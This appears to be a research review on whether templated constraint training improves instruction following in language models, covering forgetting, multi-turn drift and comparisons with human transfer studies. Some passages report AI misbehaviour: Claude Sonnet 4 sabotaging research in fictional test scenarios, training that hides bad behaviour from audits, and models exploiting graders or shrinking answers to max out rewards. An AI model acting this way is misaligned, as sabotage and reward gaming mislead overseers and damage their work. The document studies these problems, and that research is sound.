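Researchers can also change the activations and see how the answer changes. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, gave a model pairs of prompts that were identical except for one constraint. They then calculated the average difference in the activations:

v = average of (activations with the constraint − activations without it)

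Steering, which adds a scaled version of v while the model writes, should push the output towards the constraint even when the prompt doesn't mention the constraint. This worked to some extent for formats such as JSON or all lower case. Without a written instruction, four models met the format constraints about 10% of the time without steering and about 30% of the time with it. When the prompt did include the constraint, steering clearly helped two of the four.

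Stolfo and colleagues calculated a separate vector for each format and each keyword, which fits the idea of separate routines. To exclude a word, they subtracted the vector for including it, because the vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely.

Stolfo and colleagues got a more encouraging result for length. They calculated a vector from vague requests such as "The answer should be brief" and found that it helped the model keep to exact limits of one to five sentences. The model therefore seems to represent vague requests for brevity and numerical limits in related ways, which could help a tenant who asks for a short email. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that training on constraints that need judgement improved performance on constraints that a program can check. Stolfo and colleagues didn't test whether a vector from numerical limits would help with vague requests,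 which is the direction that matters for templated training.

Vectors from instruction-tuned models also worked in the base versions of those models, and in Gemma 2 2B they worked better than vectors from the base model itself. So the base model could already act on these signals, and instruction tuning may have made them clearer.

However, steering is weaker evidence of a mechanism than it seems. *Who is In Charge?*, a study of conflicts between developer and user instructions, found that steering in even random directions increased compliance. A steering effect is therefore little evidence of a mechanism unless it is larger than the effect of steering in a random direction by the same amount. Heo and colleagues made that comparison.

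### Shared components can mean more interference

Thorndike expected practice on one task to help with a second when the two share elements. Similarly, training a model on one task might be expected to help with another that uses the same internal components, but Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for very different tasks in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*.

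Researchers studied sentiment classification, question answering and translation in four small models with 124 million to seven billion parameters. For each task, they estimated which connections between components mattered most by calculating how much the output would change if those connections carried corrupted information. They then fine-tuned a model on one task and tested it on another. Performance on the second task generally fell, and fell further when the tasks shared more of their important components.

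This correlation could have another cause, so Li, Sen and colleagues also froze the shared components and trained only the rest of the model. Performance on the second task then partly recovered, which is evidence that changing the shared components caused some of the damage.

This doesn't refute Thorndike, since two tasks can use the same component in different ways. Playing the piano and typing both use the fingers, but practising one doesn't necessarily help with the other. The study also covered only very dissimilar tasks. Two kinds of length constraint might share components, so that training on one helps with the other.

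It is similarly hard to tell what constraint training changes. *MulDimIF* (2025) reports that training on varied constraints improved models mainly by changing their attention modules, which control how a model uses earlier tokens. That result is equally consistent with models learning to keep track of requirements as they write and with models learning to look for particular phrases. Li, Sen and colleagues also found that the layers that changed most during fine-tuning often weren't the most important for the task, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

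### Switched on or newly learned?

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning matters less than whether training makes existing behaviour more likely or adds behaviour that was previously out of reach. SFT and reinforcement learning can each have both effects. Good written examples can show a model something it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does.

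Training on templated constraints might work in one of two ways, which lead to different predictions. It might make the model more likely to notice and check requirements, which it can already do. Or it might teach the model new routines for particular kinds of constraint.

| Test | If training switches on an existing ability | If training teaches new routines |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | A few examples bring most of the gain | The gain keeps growing with more examples |
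| Choice of templates | Matters little | Matters a great deal |
| Unfamiliar constraints | Improve almost as much as familiar ones | Improve only where they share steps with familiar ones |
| Constraints that need judgement | Improve | Change little |
| A prompt that tells the untrained model to list and check each requirement | Brings much of the same gain | Brings little of it |
| Probes | Work across types of constraint | Work only within a type |

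The evidence is mixed but seems to favour the idea that this training teaches new routines. Training on other constraints couldn't replace training on length and keywords, and training on one range of numbers worked less well for another. Training on code-checked constraints alone lowered Tülu 3's score on CFBench, and Heo's probes failed on new types of instruction. But scores on some of the unfamiliar formats in IFBench improved more than we would expect if training taught new routines.

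GRPO probably begins by making existing behaviour more common in either case, because it can reinforce only what the model writes. If a model satisfies a constraint in 5% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 16 answers passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. If it succeeds in only 0.1%, the chance is about 1.6%, and it learns nothing about that constraint from most prompts. A long run can still gradually produce new behaviour, since small improvements make harder answers more likely.

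Both hypotheses may be partly right. Modern assistants already tend to follow requests, as Hewitt's experiments would lead us to expect, so they may need little training to recognize that an answer should be short. Practice would help most with specific skills, such as writing exactly seven sentences or using only words with a prime number of letters. If so, templated training would do little to improve the tenant's email, because the model would already recognize that she wants it short, and practice at counting wouldn't teach it how much her landlord is willing to read.

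A benchmark score can't distinguish between these possibilities. In the tests for *UNSPECIFIC*, two models could satisfy similar shares of specific constraints but very different shares of general ones. A simple test would be to prompt the untrained model to list every requirement and check each one before answering. If this produced most of the gain that training gives on unfamiliar constraints, the training would mainly have elicited something the model could already do, and a developer could get much the same benefit by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

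## How long does the gain last?

A gain from templated constraint training can disappear, though not through disuse. Later training can overwrite it, it can fade during a long conversation or a long agent task, or people can start making requests that the training didn't prepare the model for.

Nearly every commercial model goes through more training after constraint training, which could erode the gain. Nemotron-Cascade 2 puts constraint training first, so whatever the model learns there has to last through every later stage.

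### When a model learns something else

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a neural network trains on a new task. The same parameters serve many tasks, so changes that improve performance on the new data can make an old ability worse, and nothing in the new data corrects this. Researchers have known about the problem since the 1980s.

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared popular models fine-tuned for maths or coding with the original models. The figures are averages over eight pairs for each subject.

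| Later fine-tuning | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024, competition maths | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| Maths | IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Maths | Maths problems with added constraints: constraints met | 50.1% | 21.3% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, programming | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Coding | Exactly three comment lines in a program | 31.5% | 19.1% |

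In one example, a model had to answer entirely in lower case. It found the right remainder for a polynomial but called it "R".

The IFEval scores fell by 19 and 30 points, while constraint training had raised Tülu 3's score by 11. The figures come from different models, so we can't subtract one from another. But one round of ordinary SFT can evidently lower a score by more than constraint training raises it, even on the kind of test where constraint training helps most.

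The maths problems with constraints come from MathIF, which Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built by adding one to three checkable constraints to each of 420 problems. The best of 23 reasoning models satisfied all the constraints on only 50.7% of them. To see whether reasoning training was responsible, Fu and colleagues trained four base models on maths in several ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

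| Training | All constraints met | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |

Fu and colleagues describe a consistent decline across the four models, but only one had a large drop. The other three started at about 10% and lost at most nine problems out of 420, which could be chance. Base models also have little instruction-following ability to lose, so this experiment is weaker evidence than Tang's comparison.

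A newer and stronger model had a similar loss. *TUDUM* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B fell from 88.6% to 72.9% on IFEval after SFT on reasoning in Turkish. Reinforcement learning on maths then raised the score to 75.7% at best, recovering less than a fifth of the loss.

Tang and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the loss without further training. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model then reads that answer and writes its own. With the maths models, this method scored 53.8% on AIME and 69.8% on IFEval. The method works because the original model never changed, so the result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model can regain its old ability. The developer also has to run two models for every request.

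### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Most of these losses followed SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO by training models on one task and testing them on several others. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Trained on | Method | Gain on that task | Average loss on other tasks |
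|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval constraints | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| IFEval constraints | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. When the model trained on MMLU or Countdown, the other tasks included IFEval, so these rows suggest that later reinforcement learning reduces instruction following much less than later SFT does. But the rows are averages, and the loss on IFEval itself could be larger.

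Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model being trained has just written. GRPO uses such answers, while their SFT used answers from a larger model. SFT caused little or no forgetting when they instead had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained it on the correct ones. Answers written only once, before training began, were not enough to achieve this.

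Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a reason why on-policy data helps. A task usually has many good answers, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to settle on a way of succeeding that is close to what it already did. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers:

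KL = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here q(y) is the probability of answer y before training and p(y) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a model gives a correct long solution 50% of the time, a correct short one 30% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio of long to short solutions the same, so that their probabilities become 62.5% and 37.5%. The divergence is then ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. SFT on short solutions pushes the model towards writing the short one every time, which would give a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20. Both models would then always be right, but the second would have moved much further from where it started.

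Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits and clothes. In language models, with IFEval among the tests of earlier abilities, it explained 71%. They averaged the divergence over the starting model's answers, which predicted forgetting slightly better than averaging over the trained model's. In the image experiment, they also worked out which correct labels would move the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that how far the model moves matters more than the training method.

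The distance may not be the whole explanation, because it did not always predict forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) offers an explanation based on the model's internal circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task. In a three-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. All three studies found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but this does not establish whether it generalises better. The studies tested models with at most eight billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models may behave differently.

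### Does it help to put constraint training last?

A developer could try to protect the gain by leaving constraint training until the end. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* describes GRPO training on maths and on IFTrain's templated constraints, in both orders. When the constraints came second, scores on IFEval and IFBench rose, but the maths score dropped sharply. A penalty for moving away from the earlier model prevented most of that drop at one setting, but that setting also gave the smallest gains on constraints.

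This is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always does little damage. Chen's results also suggest this, since the largest loss under GRPO in the table above came from training on constraints. A reward that ignores most of the answer may allow more damage than one that depends on solving the problem.

When the model trained on constraints first, it had trouble learning maths afterwards. With GRPO, a model learns only from prompts on which some of its answers succeed and others fail. These made up 33.6% of the prompts at the start of the maths stage, but only 1.6% after 20 steps. By then the model had improved on many problems, but it still failed every time on 50.8% of the prompts and had almost nothing left to learn from. Constraint training had also made it more likely to open with an answer instead of working step by step, which made correct solutions harder to find.

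In models that had not been through the constraint stage, maths training raised the average IFEval score by 6.5 points for one model and 7.9 for the other. But the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 answers passed fell by 9.8 and 11.4 points. The models succeeded more consistently on some prompts and failed more consistently on others. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the increase in prompts on which the model never succeeded. Each set-up in this study had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

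Another option is replay, which means mixing some of the old training data into the new. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replaying instruction-following data from the original model's training, along with new examples that the original model generated. Replay is simple when the old data is available, but many developers start from a model whose training data they don't have.

### Thirty messages later

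Even if the parameters don't change, a model may stop following an instruction as a conversation grows. The tenant who asks for no commas "from now on" needs the rule to hold in every later draft. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, even if it doesn't get worse at following the rule. If it had a 99% chance of obeying the rule in each draft, the chance of getting through 30 drafts without a mistake would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

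Models get worse at following constraints as a conversation goes on. In Canaverde's test, accuracy on three constraints given at the start fell by 38% over 50 turns. This test is the closest available measure of what the tenant needs.

Laban and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete requests, such as a word problem about how long a job will take, into several messages. The first message gave the general aim, and each later one added a single detail. Mehta and colleagues report that performance dropped by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole request at once.

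The two figures are nearly the same but measure different things. Canaverde's models had all three constraints from the start and gradually stopped following them. Laban's models didn't have the whole request until the last message, so they could go wrong by guessing missing details and sticking to those guesses. A model faces the same problem as Laban's when a tenant mentions the broken boiler first and the lease renewal four messages later.

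It is hard to say how much newer models have improved, because researchers have changed the tests as well as the models. The strongest model on ComplexIF, a test from 2026, met every constraint on fewer than half of the tasks that code can check. Training on single-turn requests with expert rubrics nearly doubled one small model's score for retaining instructions. It is unknown whether training on templated constraints would do the same over 50 turns, because Pyatkin's multi-turn experiment placed the constraint in the latest message.

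An agent can also move far from its instructions without receiving new messages, because it may write thousands of words of reasoning before it acts. Fu and colleagues found that reasoning models met fewer constraints when they reasoned for longer. This alone doesn't show that length is the cause, because harder problems also lead to longer reasoning. The researchers therefore made one small model reason for longer about the same school maths problems by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The share of constraints it met fell steadily as they did this more often. This supports the idea that distance from the instruction matters, although models aren't usually forced to continue in this way.

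### Losing track of a rule or failing to apply it

A model can break a rule because the rule no longer influences what it writes, or because it applies the rule badly. A reminder should fix the first problem, but the second needs a different remedy.

Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, just before it wrote the answer. The model then met all of them on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, so some of its failures probably came from forgetting the constraints. But even with this reminder, it broke at least one constraint on about 41% of problems, so most of its original failures seem to come from difficulty applying the constraints. The reminder also lowered the share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%.

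*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* gives an example of the second kind. A user asked for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, to find mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German, and said the answer could not contain commas. A model given no role wrote only the pattern and passed. When the user asked it to act as an analyst, it added an explanation containing four commas, including a note that the pattern had no commas "as per your instruction". The model still referred to the rule but applied it only to the pattern instead of the whole answer.

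Templated training might help with this kind of failure, because the checks cover the entire answer and a single forbidden comma loses the reward. It gives the model less practice at remembering the constraint, which usually comes shortly before the answer.

### When people ask in a different way

The analyst example comes from a larger experiment on personas, the roles that people ask a model to adopt. The researchers took real requests that included a persona and made two versions of each, with and without it. They added the same IFEval-style constraints to both versions and continued each conversation with a simulated user for up to five turns. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model met every constraint, for five of the eight models.

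| Model | No persona | Persona | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −17.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | −20.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | −30.1 |

With the persona, compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the answer, such as required and forbidden words, length limits and fixed closing phrases, and least for constraints on its outer structure, such as titles and section labels. The researchers suggest that a role encourages the model to explain and elaborate, which conflicts with rules about what it may write. A title takes only one line and doesn't restrict the rest of the answer. Persona answers were longer, but adjusting for length made almost no difference to the fall in compliance.

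All eight models scored between 75% and 89% without a persona, but only between 52% and 60% with one. A high score on plain prompts therefore did little to prevent a low score with a persona. The narrow range could also mean that something about the persona prompts made certain constraints very hard to meet, but the paper doesn't report the results for individual constraints that would settle this. The persona answers were not necessarily worse overall. For most of the models, a judging model found more expert detail in them, and many users might accept a few forbidden commas in exchange for that detail.

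Both versions had the same constraints, so the loss came from a change in the rest of the request. IFEval's templates never ask for a persona, so someone who wants an email "as a housing lawyer" may get less benefit from constraint training, even if the model has practised the other constraints many times.

New users may also write in another language, and a gain in English may not carry over. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a round of reinforcement learning raised a model's English IFEval score from 66.4% to 82.8%, while its score on a Hindi version fell from 52.7% to 50.6%. Another test of translated instructions improved by 12 points, so the decline was not general. In a separate comparison, a further round of training raised the Hindi score to 72.3%, which shows that the model could still learn to do well on that test.

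Fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose makes it especially likely to mishandle unexpected requests. Tang and colleagues trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. When a description was in another language, the models replied in that language 77.3% of the time before this training and 1.9% of the time afterwards. One of the fine-tuned models also replied to the message "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate.

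### Following the gain through later training

None of these studies trains a model on templated constraints and then tracks far transfer through later stages. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* comes closest, because it follows constraint training with maths training. But it mainly examines whether the first stage leaves the model able to learn the second, and it tests instruction following with constraints that a program can check. Most of the other studies measure how much of its instruction-following ability a model loses, without separating the part that came from templates.

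A suitable experiment would train one copy of a model on requests with templated constraints, rewarding it for both passing the checks and quality. A control copy would train on the same requests without the constraints, rewarded for quality alone. Both would then go through the same later training, such as SFT on maths, SFT on customer service and reinforcement learning on code. After each stage, the researchers would test both copies on familiar and unfamiliar constraints, expert-written requests and long conversations, and ideally with people who need the answers.

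The share of the gain that survives would be

Retention = (A₁ − B₁) / (A₀ − B₀)

where A is the score of the copy trained on constraints, B is the score of the other copy, and 0 and 1 mark the times before and after the later training. Suppose that A falls from 60% to 48% and B from 50% to 44%. Looking at A alone, we would think that the later training had wiped out the whole ten-point advantage. But A is still four points ahead, so 40% of the gain has survived, and the rest of the fall is forgetting that would have happened anyway.

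The experiment should also measure relearning. If the first copy loses its lead but regains it after 500 examples, while the second needs 5,000 to reach the same level, the early training has had a lasting benefit. Flight instructors measure a simulator's value in the same way, by how much later training it saves.

Far transfer is hard to track mainly because the initial gain may be very small. Even with CALIF's added bonus, the average gain on AdvancedIF's expert-written requests was only 3.5 points. If later training removed half of that gain, researchers would need roughly 5,500 prompts to distinguish the remaining 1.75 points from zero, more than three times as many as AdvancedIF contains.

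## Do the human findings predict how models behave?

Research on people suggests a pessimistic argument about templated constraint training:

1. Far transfer is rare in people.
2. It is rare because people attach what they learn to specific elements of the training task.
3. Fine-tuning attaches what a model learns to specific elements in the same way.
4. Templated training will therefore not improve answers to real-world requests.

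The first three statements are each partly true, but they don't establish the fourth.

### Testing the premises about people

The first premise fits the studies that most resemble templated training. Brain training doesn't seem to improve reasoning in studies with active control groups, and only about one person in five noticed unaided that the fortress story could help with the tumour. But Barnett and Ceci conclude in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* that the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, and that nobody has tested the conditions that matter most for many questions. The amount of practice also differs, since a student in a laboratory may read one story while a model may practise on nearly 100,000 templated prompts. Nobody has given people that much practice at a constraint such as avoiding commas and then tested whether it carries over to their emails.

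The second premise names only one of several causes. Most of the students who had read the fortress story could use it once someone gave them a hint, so their main problem was not thinking of it. Other people know which example to use and still can't adapt it. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) cites a 1991 study by Novick and Holyoak in which few people transferred a mathematical procedure, even after hints about which numbers corresponded. At work, people may also fail to use their training because their boss discourages it.

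These causes have different remedies. If a model has learned only to respond to certain phrases, it needs different training. If it has learned a general routine but doesn't apply it to the tenant's email, adding a sentence to the prompt might be enough.

### Does fine-tuning attach to specific elements?

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, tested the third premise with planning problems. Each problem has several steps, some of which can happen at the same time, and the model has to find the shortest total time. This is always the duration of the slowest chain of dependent steps. The researchers wrote the same problems in ordinary language, as graphs and as Python code.

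Models trained on graphs or code usually got good at that format but did not reliably improve on the problems in ordinary language. After training on graphs, one model answered a language problem by adding up all the times in it. Lin and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say can transfer a procedure from one representation to another after very little exposure. That seems to overstate people's ability, since Indian children who did complex sums in the market struggled with similar sums at school.

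The graph training still helped the model learn the language problems later. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 53.8% on the language problems after 40 steps of training on them, but 78.2% if it had first trained on graphs for 40 steps. Training on language problems alone for 80 steps gave only 69.8%. Bransford and Schwartz called this preparation for future learning, and a test straight after the graph training would not have shown it. But the model has to learn enough in the first stage. It learned little from 40 steps on code, and later scored only 38.2% on the language problems.

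Small changes to the training data can also make a model apply a narrow habit more broadly. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, used SFT to teach a model to put its answers to maths problems in a box. On other prompts, such as requests for gift ideas, it boxed the answer only 10.3% of the time. When each training answer also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

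*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a more serious behaviour. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes acted unethically, for example by sabotaging research. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on scenarios like those in the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. Learning to give advice therefore changed what the model did when it acted by itself, a clear case of far transfer.

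The answers with reasons were probably better in other ways too, so the reasons may not account for the whole effect. But fine-tuning can evidently teach a model something broader than the features of the training task. The third premise describes training on bare examples better than it describes fine-tuning in general.

### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

Even if all three premises were true, the argument would also have to show that real-world requests share too few elements with templated ones for the training to help. Some real requests share several elements with templated ones. A person who wants a poem of exactly 16 lines would benefit from a model that has practised counting lines, but the tenant who wants a short, friendly email probably wouldn't.

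The results from models also differ from the argument's prediction that training on templates would have no effect on answers to real-world requests. Tülu 3's answers to ordinary requests got worse after training on the checks alone. When researchers added a small bonus for natural answers, the same templates led to better answers to expert-written requests. The argument is about how similar the practice is to the later task, and leaves out whether the reward covers that task at all.

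### Six pairs of findings

The table compares findings about people with the closest findings about models.

| Topic | People | Models | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared elements | Learning one line editor saved nearly all the work of learning another | Practice with other constraints could not replace practice with length and keywords | Agree |
| Varied practice | Children who threw from two distances did better at a third | A wider range of numbers worked as well as the test's own range, or better | Agree |
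| Realism | A plywood cockpit taught procedures about as well as an expensive device | No study has changed only the realism of the constraints | Untested |
| Teaching the principle, or rewarding content | An explanation of refraction helped boys hit an underwater target | Stated reasons spread a format rule beyond maths, and models rewarded for content kept writing full answers | Agree |
| Rich and narrow tasks | Counting shared rules predicts more transfer from rich tasks to narrow ones | Peng's soft constraints helped with hard ones but not the reverse, while LIFT-Train barely helped on IFBench | Agree in one study, disagree in another |
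| Gains during practice | Batters who got more hits in practice improved less | The reward reached its maximum while answers shrank | Agree |

Some of these pairs match only loosely. The children were tested at a distance between the two they had practised, while the wider training ranges in Pyatkin's experiment already included the test values. Training a model on limits of 1 to 5 and 15 to 20 sentences, then testing it on limits of about 10, would match the children's experiment more closely.

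The pair on principles combines two different approaches. Explanations tell the learner why a method works, whereas rewarding content only makes it harder to succeed without doing the task. The evidence for giving reasons comes from a format rule and from ethical behaviour. Nobody has tested whether templated training carries over better when each constraint comes with a reason.

Such a test could also show whether realism matters. One copy of a model would train on "Do not use any commas" and another on "My screen reader reads out every comma, so please leave them out", and the same program would check both copies' answers for commas. The research on simulators suggests that the detail about the screen reader would help only if the model needed it to decide what to write. The model can pass a check for commas without using that detail.

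The comparison of rich and narrow tasks depends on what counts as rich. Goldstein and colleagues found that training on IFTrain's narrow constraints raised the IFBench score by 16.0 points and the LIFT-Bench score by 2.8, a transfer ratio of 0.18. Training on LIFT-Train raised the LIFT-Bench score by 39.9 points and the IFBench score by 0.8, a ratio of 0.02. LIFT-Train asks for whole documents, but its final version leaves out constraints of the kind in IFBench, so it may teach few of the rules needed for IFBench. If so, Singley and Anderson's theory wouldn't predict much transfer.

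Shared elements are also easy to find once the results are known. Mehta and colleagues report that training on expert-written tasks raised their model's score for following system prompts by 12.4 points. They suggest the score rose because system prompts resemble the long lists of constraints in their training data. This is plausible, but they leave a controlled test to future work, and Thorndike's followers could explain almost any successful transfer the same way.

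### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Pretraining exposes a language model to far more text than any person has read, probably including many emails to landlords. The pupils in the physics experiment were learning something new, but a model may need only a little fine-tuning to use what it learned in pretraining. This could make transfer easier, or leave little for fine-tuning to improve.

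Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from the same examples. Anthropic trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, affordability for one copy and pro-American values for the other. After identical fine-tuning on those preferences, each copy generalised towards the value in its own documents. Such documents may also make the effects of fine-tuning last longer. De la Fuente and Conmy gave further harmless training to two models that had learned the same behaviour. The model first trained on documents about the behaviour lost up to 39% of the effect, and the other lost up to 88%, though they ran this comparison only once.

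Models may also be more vulnerable to interference than people, because fine-tuning can change parameters that many other tasks use. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compared people with small neural networks. Both learned where imaginary plants grow in summer and winter. A fixed angle separated each plant's summer and winter locations, and the second task used the same angle, an angle that differed by 30 degrees, or the opposite angle.

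People and networks both did better at the start of the second task when its rule was only slightly different from the first. But when they returned to the first task, they were more likely to use the second rule by mistake if it was slightly different than if it was the opposite. The effects were much larger in the networks. Some people kept the two tasks separate, which protected the first rule but meant it helped them less with the second task. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference between partly similar tasks in human brains and a neural network.

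Shared elements can therefore both help and harm the same learner. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on one task did more damage to a very different task when the two shared important components. However, Holton's networks had only two layers, so we can't use them to predict how much interference would occur in a large language model.

Many of the influences on workplace training have no equivalent in models. A model has no boss and doesn't volunteer for a course. It also doesn't keep practising after training ends, because its parameters stay the same while people use it. So although Taylor and colleagues found that the effects of training on job behaviour held steady or grew, that is no reason to expect the same of a model.

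Models have a great advantage as research subjects because researchers can copy them exactly. A person who has heard the hint can't try the tumour problem again without it, but researchers can give the same model the problem with and without the hint thousands of times. These trials measure one trained model precisely, but they don't show what would happen if researchers repeated the training.

### Can a hint bring out what a model has learned?

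Most people applied what they had learned from the fortress story once they were given a hint. Prompting could likewise help a model apply what it has learned. Some experiments on models have closely copied the human ones.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), GPT-3 was given the tumour problem alone and suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When given the fortress story first, it proposed using several weak rays. When two irrelevant stories were added, it suggested the injection again, but it returned to the weak rays when prompted to consider the earlier stories. This matches the human pattern well, although the test was informal and did not measure a success rate. GPT-3's training data may also have included the two puzzles together, since psychology texts often discuss them as a pair.

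*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) used new problems and made the choice of story harder. People and GPT-4 read one story about treating a tumour with several beams and another about sailors who wrongly believed that dolphins rescue people, because the sailors whom dolphins had pushed out to sea never returned to correct the mistake.

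The first story helps with a factory that can't get enough supplies by road or rail alone. The second helps explain why a training course worked for volunteers, who could drop out, but failed when it became compulsory. The hint said that one of the stories could help, but not which one.

| Problem | People, no hint | People, hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 6.3% | 8.7% | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
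| Training course | 20.3% | 37% | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

There are good reasons to doubt that the factory result shows a dramatic failure of retrieval in GPT-4. After the hint, GPT-4 reported using the tumour story in 14 of the 15 runs where the dolphin story was the right one, and the dolphin story in all 15 runs where the tumour story was right. People made each of these mistakes in 6 of 46 cases. GPT-4 seems to have used whatever stories it had, so the hint may have worked more as an instruction than as a reminder. Without a hint, it solved the training problem 14 times but never reported using the dolphin story, so it may have already learned about this kind of bias.

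Newer models are better at finding analogies. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank stories by how closely their underlying plots matched. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 out of 1, and two small Llama models scored about 0.35.

McGovern and colleagues also looked for knowledge that small models have but don't use. When the task was to find matching phrases in Latin sermons, a probe trained on a small model's activations scored 0.93, while prompting such models scored less than 0.18. But matching phrases usually occur close together, and a method that used only the distance between them scored 0.98. The probe may have picked up where the phrases were instead of what they had in common. On the story task, the probe did no better than prompting.

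A more basic objection to the experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4 is that the stories were still in the prompt, so the models didn't have to remember them. Templated training puts whatever it teaches into the parameters, where it may be harder to use.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) come closer to this situation in *Latent learning*. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" may fail to answer who taught Aristotle, although it can answer easily when the sentence is in the prompt. They argue that models usually apply what they learned in training only when the new task cues it. In their experiments, models generalised better when they received relevant training examples along with the new question. But the researchers had selected those examples, which is more help than a hint and closer to giving Gick and Holyoak's students the fortress story again.

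De la Fuente and Conmy did something similar with the boxed answers. When they started the model's answer with the sentence about always using a box, the model was more likely to use one. An untrained model might do the same, since the sentence is effectively an instruction. Detterman made the same objection to the human experiments.

Researchers could answer this objection by giving the same hint to a copy with templated training and a copy without it. The hint might be "List everything this person needs, then check your draft against the list." These invented scores are the share of good answers to requests like the tenant's:

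| Copy of the model | No hint | Hint | Gain from the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without templated training | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| With templated training | 51% | 63% | 12 points |

Without the hint, the trained copy seems to be only one point ahead. With the hint, it is seven points ahead, so it must have learned something it doesn't use without the hint. If the hint had raised both copies by six points, that would show only that the hint is a good prompt. Nobody has run this comparison for templated constraints.

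### What model researchers can borrow from psychology

For a model, the counterpart of an active control group is a matched copy trained without the part that is supposed to help. The boxing experiment shows how much such a comparison can change a result. Adding the reason raised the share of boxed answers by 84 points, but when de la Fuente and Conmy replaced it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the share was still 62.5%. So only 32 of the 84 points depended on what the reason said, and they have no explanation for the other 52. The neutral sentence may have worked as a shared element, if the model also wrote it when answering other questions and had learned to follow it with a box.

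Psychologists also learned to measure the outcome with tests that don't resemble the training. For models, the test needs a different grader, whether a program or a judging model, as well as different prompts. Goldstein and colleagues use the same scoring function as the reward for LIFT-Train and the score for LIFT-Bench. A model that learns to exploit the function's weaknesses would do well on both, so AdvancedIF is a better test of training on LIFT-Train.

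Kutasov and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model on scenarios resembling their test. The model behaved better on the test but not on separate automated audits. They warn that such training is risky because it hides bad behaviour without reducing it much. Training a model on IFEval's checks and then reporting its IFEval score has the same weakness, though the consequences are usually less serious.

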